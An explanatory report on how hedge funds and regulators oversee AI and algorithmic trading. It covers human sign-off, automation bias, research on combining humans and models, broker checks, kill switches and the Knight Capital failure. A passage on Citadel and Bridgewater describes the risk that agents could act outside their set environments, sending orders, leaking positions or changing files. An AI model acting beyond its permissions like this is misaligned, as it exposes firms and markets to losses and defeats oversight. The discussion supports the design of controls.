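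Sury says that D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm known for quantitative trading, lets individual desks build their own AI tools, while a central team enforces rules on which models they may use and makes sure prompts are logged. The logs don't stop a bad trade when it happens, but they let the firm reconstruct why someone bought a share, which helps it decide whether to withdraw a tool.

Citadel's statements mostly concern stock pickers. AI Street's *Citadel reveals AI assistant* quotes a Reuters report in which Umesh Subramanian, then Citadel's chief technology officer, said that the firm did not want portfolio managers "offloading their human investment judgment to AI". Citadel also runs quantitative strategies, and his remark is of little use for understanding how people oversee those.

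Sury concludes that the successful funds use language models as fast junior researchers and don't let them make decisions. That description fits Citadel's stock pickers well. It fits Bridgewater only if the sign-off there is a real decision. At Man Group, it may fit the language models but not the older statistical models that turn signals into orders.

### Funds that leave the decision to the machine

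Standard Signal, a New York start-up founded in 2026, describes itself as the first hedge fund in which AI does the trading, from research to execution, with "no human in the loop". The description appears in *Standard Signal*, a company profile published by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs it. The founder, Michael Royzen, previously ran an AI search company, and the profile gives the team size as one.

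People still act at several of the six points. Standard Signal trains its model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever decisions led to good outcomes. Royzen therefore decides what counts as a good outcome. The company argues that trading suits this method because every decision eventually proves right or wrong in the market, but luck makes those results very noisy.

Standard Signal's infrastructure, rather than the model, enforces the risk limits. This is sound design because an error that leads the model to place a bad order could also lead it to ignore the limits, while a separate program can reject the order regardless of why the model placed it. The company does not publish the limits, so outsiders can't tell whether they would stop losses at 2% or 40%.

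The company says every decision is also logged and can be inspected in real time. A human could therefore be "on the loop", watching the system and stepping in when needed, even though no human is "in the loop". But with a team of one, nobody is watching when Royzen sleeps or works on the model.

Standard Signal also reports a Sharpe ratio above 3 from live trading, but it shares the full figures only with qualified investors and does not say how long the record is. If the record covers six months, the standard error is about 1.4, so a reported 3 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 5.8. A fund that had started badly would also have been less likely to advertise its results. The record shows at most that such a system can trade, and is far too little evidence to conclude that removing people from the decision improves returns.

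The claim to be first is wrong, or at least needs a narrower definition of AI. In January 2016 Wired reported that Aidyia, a Hong Kong company co-founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had started a fund whose software made all its share trades without human intervention. Wired also described Sentient Technologies of San Francisco, which developed trading strategies by having large numbers of them compete and combining the best. Sentient later opened a fund to outside investors, and Bloomberg reported in September 2018 that the fund was closing after less than two years, with modest returns. Aidyia does not appear to have a public track record, and in 2017 Goertzel co-founded another AI business, SingularityNET.

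These endings are weak evidence against autonomy, because many small hedge funds close within a few years whether people or software make the decisions. These funds do show that it was possible to operate without people approving trades well before language models were any good. A model can now read news, filings and speeches before it decides.

Standard Signal is unusual even among today's start-ups. New firms are building their investment process around AI tools that screen companies and recommend investments, but human portfolio managers still make the final decisions, according to Hedgeweek's *AI-powered hedge fund startups seek edge over industry giants*. These firms need far fewer analysts than a traditional fund, so they have fewer people to question a recommendation before the manager accepts it.

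Traders at established firms expect to keep their jobs for some time. They call agentic traders "a long way off", citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in that view. Standard Signal, which attributes the big funds' caution to scepticism and calls it a head start, has a similar interest in the opposite view.

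### "Cognitive surrender"

Requiring a signature does not guarantee that anyone has thought about the trade. At a Bloomberg conference in New York in October 2026, Man Group's chief investment officer, Greg Bond, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which employees rely too heavily on AI output. He said human judgement, collaboration and critical thinking remained essential, particularly because human behaviour ultimately drives markets. Business Insider reported the remarks, and Hedgeweek summarised them in *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*.

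This could happen at a fund whose manager has approved 500 of the system's trades and found that most of the few rejections were mistakes. Rejecting the next trade takes an hour of work and a written explanation, while approving it takes a click. If the trade loses money, the manager can blame the model. Over time, the fund may operate as if nobody reviewed the trades, though the manager still formally approves them. It might then be worse off than a fund that openly lets its system trade alone, because its owners may have set looser limits believing that a person was checking.

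One remedy is for people to form an opinion before they see the machine's. Citadel encourages its stock-picking teams to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, not to come up with the investment case. This separation may be hard to maintain, since some of Citadel's teams have built AI versions of themselves that can do research independently. A fund could measure the problem by adding a few deliberately bad trades to the manager's list, without sending them to the market, and counting how many the manager rejects.

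The other speakers were more concerned about where agents can operate inside a firm than about who approves their trades. Andrew Janian, Citadel's interim chief technology officer, said that the firm keeps strict controls on its AI systems so that agents can't operate outside the environments set aside for them. Aaron Linsky, a partner at Bridgewater and a founding member of its AIA team, said that the problem of preventing autonomous agents from exposing the firm to security and operational risks was still unsolved. Such controls are needed in addition to trade approval because a research agent with no permission to trade could still do damage if it found a way to send an order, leak a position or change a file that the trading model reads.

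### How much autonomy firms allow

The best data on how much freedom financial firms give AI agents come from a UK survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank published with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial conduct regulator, on October 26. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies in the UK, not US funds. The survey received 196 responses, and 105 firms completed the full version with detailed questions about agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The last column converts the percentages into approximate numbers of firms:

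| What firms let agents do | Share of full-survey respondents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy and little human involvement in real time | 2% | 2 |

The percentages add up to 150% because one firm can use several kinds of agent. They are shares of firms, not of decisions or money, so a bank with one agent that files documents by itself and a bank with hundreds would each count once in the second row. The 2% is about two firms, so one more firm giving that answer would have raised it by about half.

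Even fewer respondents, no more than 9%, used agents or planned to use them within the coming year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. The most common agents helped with office work and writing code.

People do not necessarily approve the trades at the other 91%. A conventional execution algorithm or a statistical model that has sent orders for ten years may not count as an AI agent, even though nobody approves its individual trades. The survey is therefore strong evidence of how cautiously firms treat the new systems but weak evidence of how automated trading already is. Results for hedge funds with a quantitative business could easily differ, since the sample includes insurers and high-street banks.

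The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, reached a similar view in November. It judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was limited so far and wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Firms will also need to record which system started a transaction, on whose behalf, and with what authority. Without those records, a supervisor who sees a strange trade may not know which of several agents to stop.

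Many firms' supervision seems to lag behind their rules. Although 94% of full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, but only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, 凤凰网 reported. Most firms (81%) relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

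## Whether human judgement improves on the machine

The available evidence suggests that people add little by second-guessing a model's routine trades. They add more through their knowledge of unusual companies, especially when a program decides how much weight to give that knowledge. No fund appears to have published the clearest test of human oversight, which would run two versions of the same fund, with the same model and the same amount of money, and let managers reject trades in only one.

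### Returns of AI-run funds

Most AI-run funds are private, but AIEQ, an ETF launched in October 2017, has a public record. Its model runs on IBM's Watson software and picks US shares using news, social media, company accounts and analysts' reports, according to its issuer, Amplify ETFs. The fund follows the model's list, which changes monthly. The table compares AIEQ with a fund that tracks the S&P 500, using figures from ETF Central's *Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF* and *State Street SPDR S&P 500 ETF Trust*. AIEQ's figures run to October 30, 2026, and the index fund's run one trading day longer.

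| | AIEQ | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|
| Return over one year | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Return over three years | 73.6% | 81.0% |
| Return over five years | 15.2% | 74.1% |
| Volatility over five years | 22.6% | 17.0% |
| Largest fall within five years | 38.9% | 24.5% |

Over five years, $10,000 grew to about $11,500 in AIEQ and $17,400 in the index fund. AIEQ's higher fee, 0.75% a year against 0.09%, explains less than a tenth of the gap. Most of the gap opened in the first two years. The three-year and five-year figures imply that AIEQ lost about 34% between late 2021 and late 2023, while the index fund lost about 4%. AIEQ has stayed much closer to the index since then, but by taking more risk. PortfoliosLab calculates an alpha of −4.99% a year since January 2024.

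Other AI-driven ETFs have done better this year. NerdWallet's *The Best AI ETFs and How to Start Investing* lists six, with returns from 7.3% to 26.1% between January and the start of October 2026. The S&P 500 fund was up about 14% over the same period, so two of the six beat it. One of the other four invests outside the US and needs a different benchmark.

The available index figures for AI hedge funds are old. Eurekahedge's AI Hedge Fund Index of some 20 funds returned 6.3% in 2019 and 2% in 2020 up to late August, when the S&P 500 was up 5.3% for the year, according to Kahn (2020), in *Can an A.I. hedge fund beat the market?* In the last three of those months, as shares recovered from the pandemic crash, the index gained 1.5% and the S&P 500 more than 12%. Kahn concludes that most AI systems struggled with the crash and the rebound. That may be right, but many hedge funds also bet against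 some shares, so they tend to lag in a rally whether people or machines make the decisions. Hedge funds run by people would be a fairer benchmark than the S&P 500.

Bridgewater offers a fairer comparison because it runs both kinds of fund. Its machine-learning fund, AIA Macro, gained 16.4% in 2026 up to September 29, while its flagship, Pure Alpha, gained 18.4% in nine months, according to unnamed people cited in Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026). Their returns this year are therefore similar, though Bridgewater doesn't publish how much risk each fund took. AIA Macro has returned 13.2% a year since late 2023 and now manages more than $4.5 billion. The comparison doesn't show how a fund would perform without people, since a manager reportedly approves even AIA Macro's trades.

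Numerai, a San Francisco hedge fund that Richard Craib founded in 2015, gets many of its forecasts from outsiders. It gives them encoded market data, so they can train models without knowing which company each row describes. Participants submit predictions and can stake Numerai's cryptocurrency on them. Numerai combines the predictions into a single forecast, giving more weight to those with larger stakes. Participants then gain cryptocurrency or lose part of their stake, depending on how well their predictions perform.

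Pooling works best when the models make different mistakes. If 100 equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them removes only about half of the error variance, and adding a thousand similar models would remove hardly any more. Outside AI agents can now also research, build and submit models by themselves, and have done so in more than 100,000 sessions, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*.

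According to press reports, Numerai lost about 17% in 2023 and gained about 25% in 2024, so an investor who stayed for both years ended up only about 4% ahead. Even so, the firm's assets rose from about $540 million to more than $900 million in the year to December 2026, and it plans to close its main fund to new investors at $1 billion. Much of that growth is probably new money, so the increase is better evidence of investors' confidence than of the models' skill.

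### Short records and missing failures

Three years of returns, or even five, can't settle whether a fund has skill. If a fund's yearly returns have volatility σ, its average return over T years has a standard error of σ ÷ √T. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by σ, so its own standard error is roughly 1 ÷ √T:

| Years observed | Standard error of the yearly Sharpe ratio | Ratio needed to be two standard errors above zero |
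|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The formula assumes that one month's return doesn't help predict the next and that returns roughly follow a bell curve. A fund that earns a little most months and occasionally loses a great deal can look excellent for years, and the formula will then understate the uncertainty.

AIA Macro has just under three years of results. If its volatility were 10% and cash had paid 4.5% a year, which are only guesses, its Sharpe ratio would be about 0.9, with a 95% range from −0.3 to 2.0. Comparing two funds is often harder still. The standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios is about √(2(1 − ρ) ÷ T), where ρ is the correlation of their returns and T is the number of years of returns. If human oversight raised a fund's ratio by 0.3, and the returns of the supervised and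 unsupervised versions had a correlation of 0.8, confirming the improvement would take about 18 years.

The funds with a track record are also a selected group. Suppose 100 funds with no skill start trading, and those with a negative Sharpe ratio close after two years. About 50 survive, with an average ratio of 0.56, although every fund's true ratio is zero. A database that drops the closed funds would make the industry look modestly skilled.

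Kahn's article gives an example of a failure that is missing from a fund's official record. John Flowers, whose system traded without human control, lost the whole $1 million that he and his partners put up in 2017. He says the system then made about 60% in 2018. He set up his hedge fund, Next Alpha, in January 2019. It returned 40% between April 2019 and April 2020, while the S&P 500 lost 4.9%.

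Large firms can produce the same effect honestly, by opening successful trials to clients and quietly ending the rest. AIA Macro's record starts in late 2023, but Bridgewater opened the fund to clients in July 2024, so the record presumably includes the earlier trial. Investors don't always wait for a long record. Knab (2026) reports in *No human in the loop* that Tekedia Capital has already invested in Standard Signal, the one-person start-up whose AI makes every trade.

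### Nineteen years of hedge funds

A larger sample helps with both problems. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared systematic hedge funds, which trade by rules with little or no daily human intervention, with discretionary ones, where people make the decisions. The study started from more than 9,000 funds and used returns from June 1996 to December 2014. It kept funds that had since closed and removed returns from before each fund joined the database, because funds tend to add those earlier returns only if they are good.

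They then subtracted what each group would have earned from well-known sources of return, such as the share market, bonds and recent winners. The appraisal ratio in the last column is the remaining return, or alpha, divided by its volatility:

| Type of fund | Yearly return above cash | Alpha | Volatility of what remains | Appraisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 5.0% | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
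| Discretionary macro | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 2.9% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Discretionary equity | 4.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

The difference in alpha between systematic and discretionary funds is not statistically significant for either macro or equity funds. Systematic macro funds led by 3.3 percentage points a year, but that is only 1.66 standard errors, and the gap for equity funds was 0.1 points. The spread between good and bad managers was about as wide in both groups, so which fund an investor chose mattered more than whether it was systematic or discretionary.

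The macro result also depends partly on one adjustment. Over the period, buyers lost money on options that pay out when the S&P 500 moves sharply, as buyers of insurance usually do, and Harvey and colleagues credited macro funds for behaving like such options. This added 3.2 points to the systematic funds' alpha and 1.3 to the discretionary funds'. Without it, the gap between the two groups would be closer to 1.4 points. Harvey and colleagues also left out trend-following in futures as a known source of return because few people had documented it by 1996. Including it would probably have lowered the systematic macro alpha further.

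All four researchers had ties to Man Group, which sells systematic funds. Rattray was its chief investment officer, van Hemert worked in its quantitative unit, Sinclair had worked there until 2017, and Harvey advised the firm. They had a commercial interest in showing that investors are wrong to distrust systematic funds. But they found little difference in performance between systematic funds and those run by human judgement, and they warn readers not to conclude that systematic funds are superior.

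The study provides less evidence about oversight than its title suggests. A program labelled a fund systematic if its description contained any of six word fragments, including "model", "computer" and "system", so it would have misclassified a stock picker who advertised a valuation model. People at systematic funds still write the rules and can step in, and many discretionary managers use models. The comparison also ends before most funds used modern machine learning.

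### Analysts, a model and the two combined

Forecasts give a much bigger sample than fund returns, because thousands of people and one program can forecast the same share's price at the same time. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, collected 948,054 forecasts of share prices 12 months ahead, made by 11,341 analysts at 820 brokerages and covering 6,190 companies. They trained an "AI analyst", a combination of several machine-learning models, on company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of companies' disclosures, but not on the analysts' own forecasts. In each comparison, they counted the forecast with the smaller squared error as the more accurate.

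The researchers revised their percentages between the 2022 draft and publication in 2024. In the published version, the AI analyst beat the human in 54.5% of forecasts from 2001 to 2018, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). When the researchers added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs, the combined version beat the analysts in 57.8% of cases, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), and beat the AI-only version in 54.8%, according to a summary by Alpha Architect.

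These margins are small, and the combination still did worse than the AI alone in more than two cases out of five. It helped more with extreme errors, avoiding about 90% of the analysts' and 40% of the AI's. The draft defines an extreme error as one larger than 90% of all analysts' errors on the same company in the previous three years. For a leveraged fund, avoiding a few extreme errors can be worth more than a slightly better average.

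Human analysts did best on companies that were small and thinly traded, drew their value from research or staff rather than factories, operated in fast-changing industries, or were in danger of failing. The AI did best where there was a lot of public information to read. Maryland Smith Research cites the pandemic as a time when people have an advantage, but the study's sample ended in 2018, so it can't support that example.

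Bias explains little of the analysts' disadvantage. When the researchers used machine learning to predict and remove analysts' biases, the corrected forecasts beat the AI in 46.5% of cases, up from 45.5%. That closes about a fifth of the gap to 50%, whereas the draft had put that share at 69%. Alpha Architect reports no improvement. The AI's advantage in the final version therefore seems to come mostly from handling more information, which reminding analysts to stay objective won't change.

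The study is the best evidence that human judgement adds something in finance, but nobody in it overruled a machine. People supplied forecasts and the program learned how much weight to give them, whereas a manager who rejects a model's trade is judging the machine's output. Another test in the study came closer to examining how people use machines. After satellite images of car parks and similar data became available for some companies, analysts covering those companies improved relative to the AI benchmark. The gains were concentrated at brokerages that had hired AI specialists, but those brokerages may have differed in other ways.

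The advantage of pairing analysts with machines may not last. Cao and colleagues took the idea from chess, where a player with a computer could once beat a computer alone, but today's chess programs are so strong that a human partner adds little. Language models can also now read the interviews, filings and industry news that gave analysts part of their advantage before 2018.

Recent tests of trading agents don't settle whether human judgement helps, because they mostly run the model alone. Wang and Zhu's team found weak stock picking, which a good human analyst might improve on, and Chen and Pu's agent might have gained from a person looking for reasons to sell, but neither idea has been tested.

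### Overriding a good model

A person who can step in may do so at the wrong time. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for instance about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than the human. Harvey and colleagues suspect the same attitude among hedge fund investors. In 2014, systematic funds made up 31% of hedge funds but held only 26% of the assets, though they could have been smaller for many reasons.

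By contrast, *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), an experiment closer to investing, found no strong preference for humans. Participants could tie their earnings to a human fund manager or to an investment algorithm. They cared about returns, and after errors they didn't lose confidence in the algorithm any faster than in the human. But they couldn't tell skill from luck, and chased recent results from either.

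A model with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 underperforms cash in about 31% of years, and one with a ratio of 1.0 does so in 16%. A fund committee that switches off any model after a losing year would stop the first one about every three years, often just because of bad luck. One possible remedy is to give managers some control over the model. In a second study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. A fund could let managers change a position by up to a tenth, which would limit both the harm from bad adjustments and the benefit from good ones.

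### Approving without checking

The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output in place of one's own checks. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it missed the problem far more often than those working without one. Many also followed a wrong instruction from the aid although accurate readings from the other instruments contradicted it.

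Experienced professionals can make worse judgements with a language model than without one. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. With GPT-4, the consultants worked faster and better on most tasks. The researchers also chose one problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and on it consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The problem required them to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes, which is similar to an analyst's work. A current model might well solve it, but its remaining mistakes would then be rarer and harder to spot.

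No comparable experiment seems to exist for fund managers approving trades. The "cognitive surrender" that Man Group's investment chief warned about is plausible, but how often it happens at funds is unknown.

### Too little time or information

Even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen gave people a risk score to help them predict whether borrowers would repay loans and whether criminal defendants would return to court. Participants couldn't judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions, and they didn't rely on the score more when it was more accurate. They were members of the public rather than bankers, but a fund manager's task is harder in one respect, because even a good trade loses money nearly half the time, whereas a loan either defaults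 or doesn't.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that people were more likely to move away from an AI's wrong prediction when they had longer to think. Participants were predicting students' results, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with trades. If the effect also holds for trading, a manager with 20 seconds per share will mostly confirm what the model proposed.

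*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI was already better. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' result. In most of the pooled experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, while in the analyst study a program did the combining, with years of past errors to learn from.

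### Which decisions to leave to people

A human veto is most useful when the model is rarely badly wrong but the losses are large. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equal trades with an average profit of 0.1%, 20 lose 10% each because of something missing from the model's data, such as a fraud investigation, and the other 980 make about 0.3% each. A reviewer who blocks ten of the bad trades and mistakenly blocks 50 good ones raises the total profit by about 85%. Blocking only one bad trade and 50 good ones lowers it by about 5%. The reviewer increases profit by blocking fewer than about 33 good trades for each bad one.

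That calculation favours giving people the cases where they have information the model lacks: companies near failure, thinly traded shares, and events without a close parallel in the training data. The evidence is moderately strong for individual companies, since it rests on nearly a million forecasts, but weak for market-wide shocks. The AI hedge funds' poor results in 2020 fit the argument, but nobody has shown that people who stepped in that year did better than the models they overruled.

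The case for human review of new models rests mainly on reasoning, because no published experiment compares models that passed a human review with models that went straight into trading. A committee can take weeks to decide, ask how many versions the researchers tried, and demand tests on data the model has never seen. There is no time for this when a trade must go out by Monday morning. But a committee impressed by a good recent record will make the same mistake as Germann and Merkle's participants.

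The case for reviewing every ordinary trade is the weakest. Harvey and colleagues found no clear advantage for funds where people make the daily decisions, and the experiments give several reasons to expect routine review to change nothing or remove good trades. A fund whose analysts have useful opinions would probably do better to record those opinions as forecasts and train the model to identify which analysts are reliable.

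## Automatic limits on orders and trading halts

Because people react too slowly to stop the fastest faults, funds, brokers and exchanges rely on automatic controls, which an order meets in roughly this sequence:

| Control | Who sets it | What triggers it | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's own limits | The fund | An order that would take a position, leverage or losses past a set number | Mistakes that stay within the numbers |
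| Broker's checks | The broker, under SEC rules | An order that is too large, badly priced or a duplicate, or that exceeds the customer's credit | Positions the customer holds through other brokers |
| Kill switch | The fund, broker or exchange | A person's decision, or losses or message counts above a threshold | Trades that have already happened |
| Price band for one share | The exchanges, with SEC approval | A price too far from its recent average | Slow falls |
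| Market-wide halt | The exchanges, with SEC approval | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Crashes in single shares or outside normal hours |

### The fund's own limits

Software that checks a new order against the fund's position limit has to count orders that are still waiting to trade:

current position + open orders + new order ≤ limit

An automatic check on position limits should count open orders as well as current holdings. Suppose a fund may own up to $10 million of a stock, already owns $8 million, and has open orders to buy another $1.5 million. A further order for $1 million should fail the check, because the fund would own $10.5 million if every order were filled. Software that counted only current holdings would allow it. Knight Capital, a large broker, had position limits with this flaw in 2012, when faulty software cost it more than $460 million,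 according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

A dollar limit also depends on correct prices. If a data feed shows a $50 share at $5, a program allowed to buy $10 million of the stock could order 2 million shares instead of 200,000, unless the check uses a separate source of prices. Other mistakes stay within every limit. If a programmer reverses the sign of the forecasts, the fund will buy the shares with the worst outlook, in normal amounts.

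### The broker's checks

Most funds reach an exchange through a broker, which must check their orders too. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that let customers send orders straight to the market, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). These brokers must have controls that:

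- block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the broker past a preset capital limit;
- reject duplicates and orders whose price or size is clearly wrong;
- block trading in securities that the customer or broker may not trade;
- keep unauthorized people out of the trading systems;
- send trade reports immediately to the staff who watch for misconduct.

The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains how its staff interpret the rule. A broker may check an order by hand only if no electronic system is involved before the trade, so in practice software does nearly all the checking. The controls also apply to market makers' quotes. Only the broker can adjust the limits, so a fund that reaches its credit limit can't raise it. The broker may use software from an exchange or another supplier that is independent of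 the customer, but must verify that the software works. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Each broker, not the SEC, sets the limits according to the customer's business, finances and usual trading, and must be able to justify them. A broker might give the pension fund in the earlier example a credit limit of $40 million and reject any single order above $30 million. The fund's $25 million purchase would pass, but with an extra zero it would be a $250 million order and fail both checks. A $25 million order for the wrong company would probably pass.

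A broker's credit limit covers only the customer's trading through that broker. A fund with a $40 million limit at each of five brokers could trade $200 million before all of them stopped it. The rule also doesn't apply to futures, so a fund could stay within its limits for shares while taking a much larger risk through share index futures.

### Kill switches

When a fault gets past these checks, someone has to stop the system. A fund can cut off one strategy, a broker can cut off a customer, and an exchange can cut off a member. These cutoffs are much narrower than the market-wide AI kill switches that some people have proposed. After any of them, the firm still holds its existing positions, as in the earlier example of the two bank shares.

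A program can also trigger the switch, for example when a strategy's losses pass a threshold. The threshold is hard to choose because sound strategies have bad days too. If a strategy's daily returns average zero, have a volatility of 1% and follow a bell curve, it will lose more than 2% on about six days a year. A 3% threshold would cause a false alarm only about once in three years, but a real fault could do 50% more damage than under a 2% threshold before the program stopped it. Real returns include more extreme days than a bell curve, so false alarms would be more common.

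### Rules for futures and in Europe

For futures, the CFTC's electronic trading risk principles, adopted in December 2020, put the main duty on exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It must also apply automatic checks of its choice to all electronic orders and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The abandoned Regulation Automated Trading would also have covered brokers and trading firms.

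The EU's rules, which took effect in 2018, are much more detailed. An investment firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it and before any substantial change. The firm must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends, and be able to cancel all its open orders immediately. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. If an algorithm repeats the same strategy more than a set number of times, the firm's system must shut it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

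Detailed rules make it easier for a supervisor to check whether a firm has complied, while broad principles leave more room for new kinds of system. Knight Capital's failure in 2012 shows the weakness of relying on either.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a program for retail orders on August 1, and Knight had written new code so that its customers could take part.

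The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. Power Peg had relied on a count of completed trades to stop once a customer's order was filled. Knight's programmers moved that counter in 2005 and didn't retest the function, so nobody knew that it could no longer stop.

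Knight began installing the new code on July 27. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg.

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's systems began sending emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the opening. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived.

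After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders for each customer order it received, even after the customer order had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer orders were filled but didn't pass this on to the router. Over about 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was about 100 shares, so individual orders would not have looked suspiciously large.

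Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions.

Senior employees saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the trades went into an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring program showed positions without their limits, produced no automatic alerts, and fell behind when volume was high. At that morning's average pace, Knight would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second, but no software stopped orders once the limit was passed.

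Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so incoming orders activated it there as well.

A simple comparison of the router's incoming and outgoing orders would have stopped most of this, since a router should never trade more shares than it was told to. The EU's later testing requirement might not have helped, because the new code worked wherever Knight had installed it. The EU's limit on repetition is better suited to this kind of fault. But the SEC found that Knight was already breaking the market access rule. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and judged them sufficient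 without considering that the router might malfunction. In October of that year, a different system mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed little beyond that particular problem.

### Price bands for single shares

Knight's faulty orders moved prices for everyone else in the market. Since 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down has restricted how far a stock's price can move within a few minutes, whoever is trading. The exchanges designed it after the crash of May 6, 2010.

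The bands depend on a reference price, usually the average trade price over the previous five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the widths. Shares of companies in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and many ETFs, can trade up to 5% above or below the reference price. Most other shares have bands of 10%. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands. The bands for the first group double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

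If a large company's reference price is $50, its shares can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. When the best offer to sell falls to $47.50, a 15-second "limit state" begins. If traders fill or cancel the orders at that price within those 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the stock's listing exchange pauses trading on every venue for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, and about 11% led to a pause. The 10,763 pauses, about 43 a day, were 22% more than in 2024. Few involved the largest companies. About 1,000 companies in the 5% group together had about one pause every two or three days.

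Because the reference price follows the market, the bands do not stop a slow fall. If a share drops steadily by 1% a minute, its price will be about 2.5% below the five-minute average. The reference price changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%, so the gap may reach about 3.5%, which is still within a 5% band. At that rate, the share could lose about 45% in an hour without triggering a trading pause.

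Until now the bands have applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. The exchanges Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to start overnight trading on December 6, 2026, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026). New bands will apply from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. The lower band will start 20% below the day's closing price or the last price at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band will start 20% above whichever is higher. If those prices are $50 and $52, the share can trade between $40 and $62.40. Reaching a band won't cause an automatic pause, but the listing exchange can halt trading in the share for the rest of the night, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

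The exchanges chose to end the bands at 4:00 a.m. so that prices could react freely to the results many companies publish before the market opens. If a trading agent makes a mistake when acting on such news at 7:00 a.m., neither set of bands will limit the effect.

### Market-wide halts

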